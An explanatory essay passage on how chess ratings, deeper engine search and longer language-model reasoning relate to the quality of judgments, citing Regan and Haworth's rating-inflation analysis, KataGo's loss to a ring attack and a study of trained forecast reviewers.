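The number s is smaller for players who notice small differences between moves, and c is larger for players who avoid bad moves more reliably. All the probabilities must sum to 1. If there are only two moves and one is worse by 0.5 on the adjusted scale, the fitted values predict that a 2700-rated player will choose the better move 86% of the time and a 1600-rated player 75%.

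Players rated 2600 made nearly the same average error, between 0.061 and 0.064, in the late 1970s, the early 1990s and the late 2000s. Regan and Haworth conclude that ratings had inflated little or not at all. Ratings based on game results can't show this by themselves, because they only compare players with opponents of their own time.

### What extra search adds

Extra search makes a chess engine better at grading moves because the rules decide some of the positions it reaches. If every line of play after a move leads to checkmate, the engine no longer has to estimate the move's value. Endgame tablebases are the extreme case, built by working back from every finished position. Usually an engine stops searching long before the game ends and estimates the positions it has reached, but by then it has played out captures and threats that a shallower search would have missed.

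People can also measure how much the extra search helps by playing the slower, deeper version against the faster one and counting the wins. Regan and Haworth could test their grades because the players already had ratings from thousands of finished games.

Even in chess and Go, a deeper search can share the weaknesses of a shallower one, because both use the same evaluation function. KataGo still lost most of its games to the ring attack when it searched ten million positions per move.

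A language model with more time to think can write a longer argument, try several approaches and look for mistakes. The extra time may let it settle a question by running a program, doing a calculation or finding the original source. But a longer argument about whether a business plan is sensible only leads to another opinion, and the model may repeat its first mistake or find a more persuasive justification for it. Language models used as judges also have biases, such as a preference for their own answers, that thinking longer won't necessarily remove.

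To find out which of two judges is better, an evaluator has to compare their verdicts with more reliable ones, because the judges can't play against each other as chess engines can.

Yuan and colleagues had one language model review another's forecasts. They didn't isolate the effect of thinking time, but averaging ten runs of the forecaster made it more accurate, so extra computation did help. An untrained reviewer made the forecasts less accurate, while a trained one improved them despite being a much smaller model than the forecaster. The trained reviewer learned from questions whose outcomes were already known. Training a reviewer of business plans the same way would take a large collection of plans and reliable information about how each one turned out.
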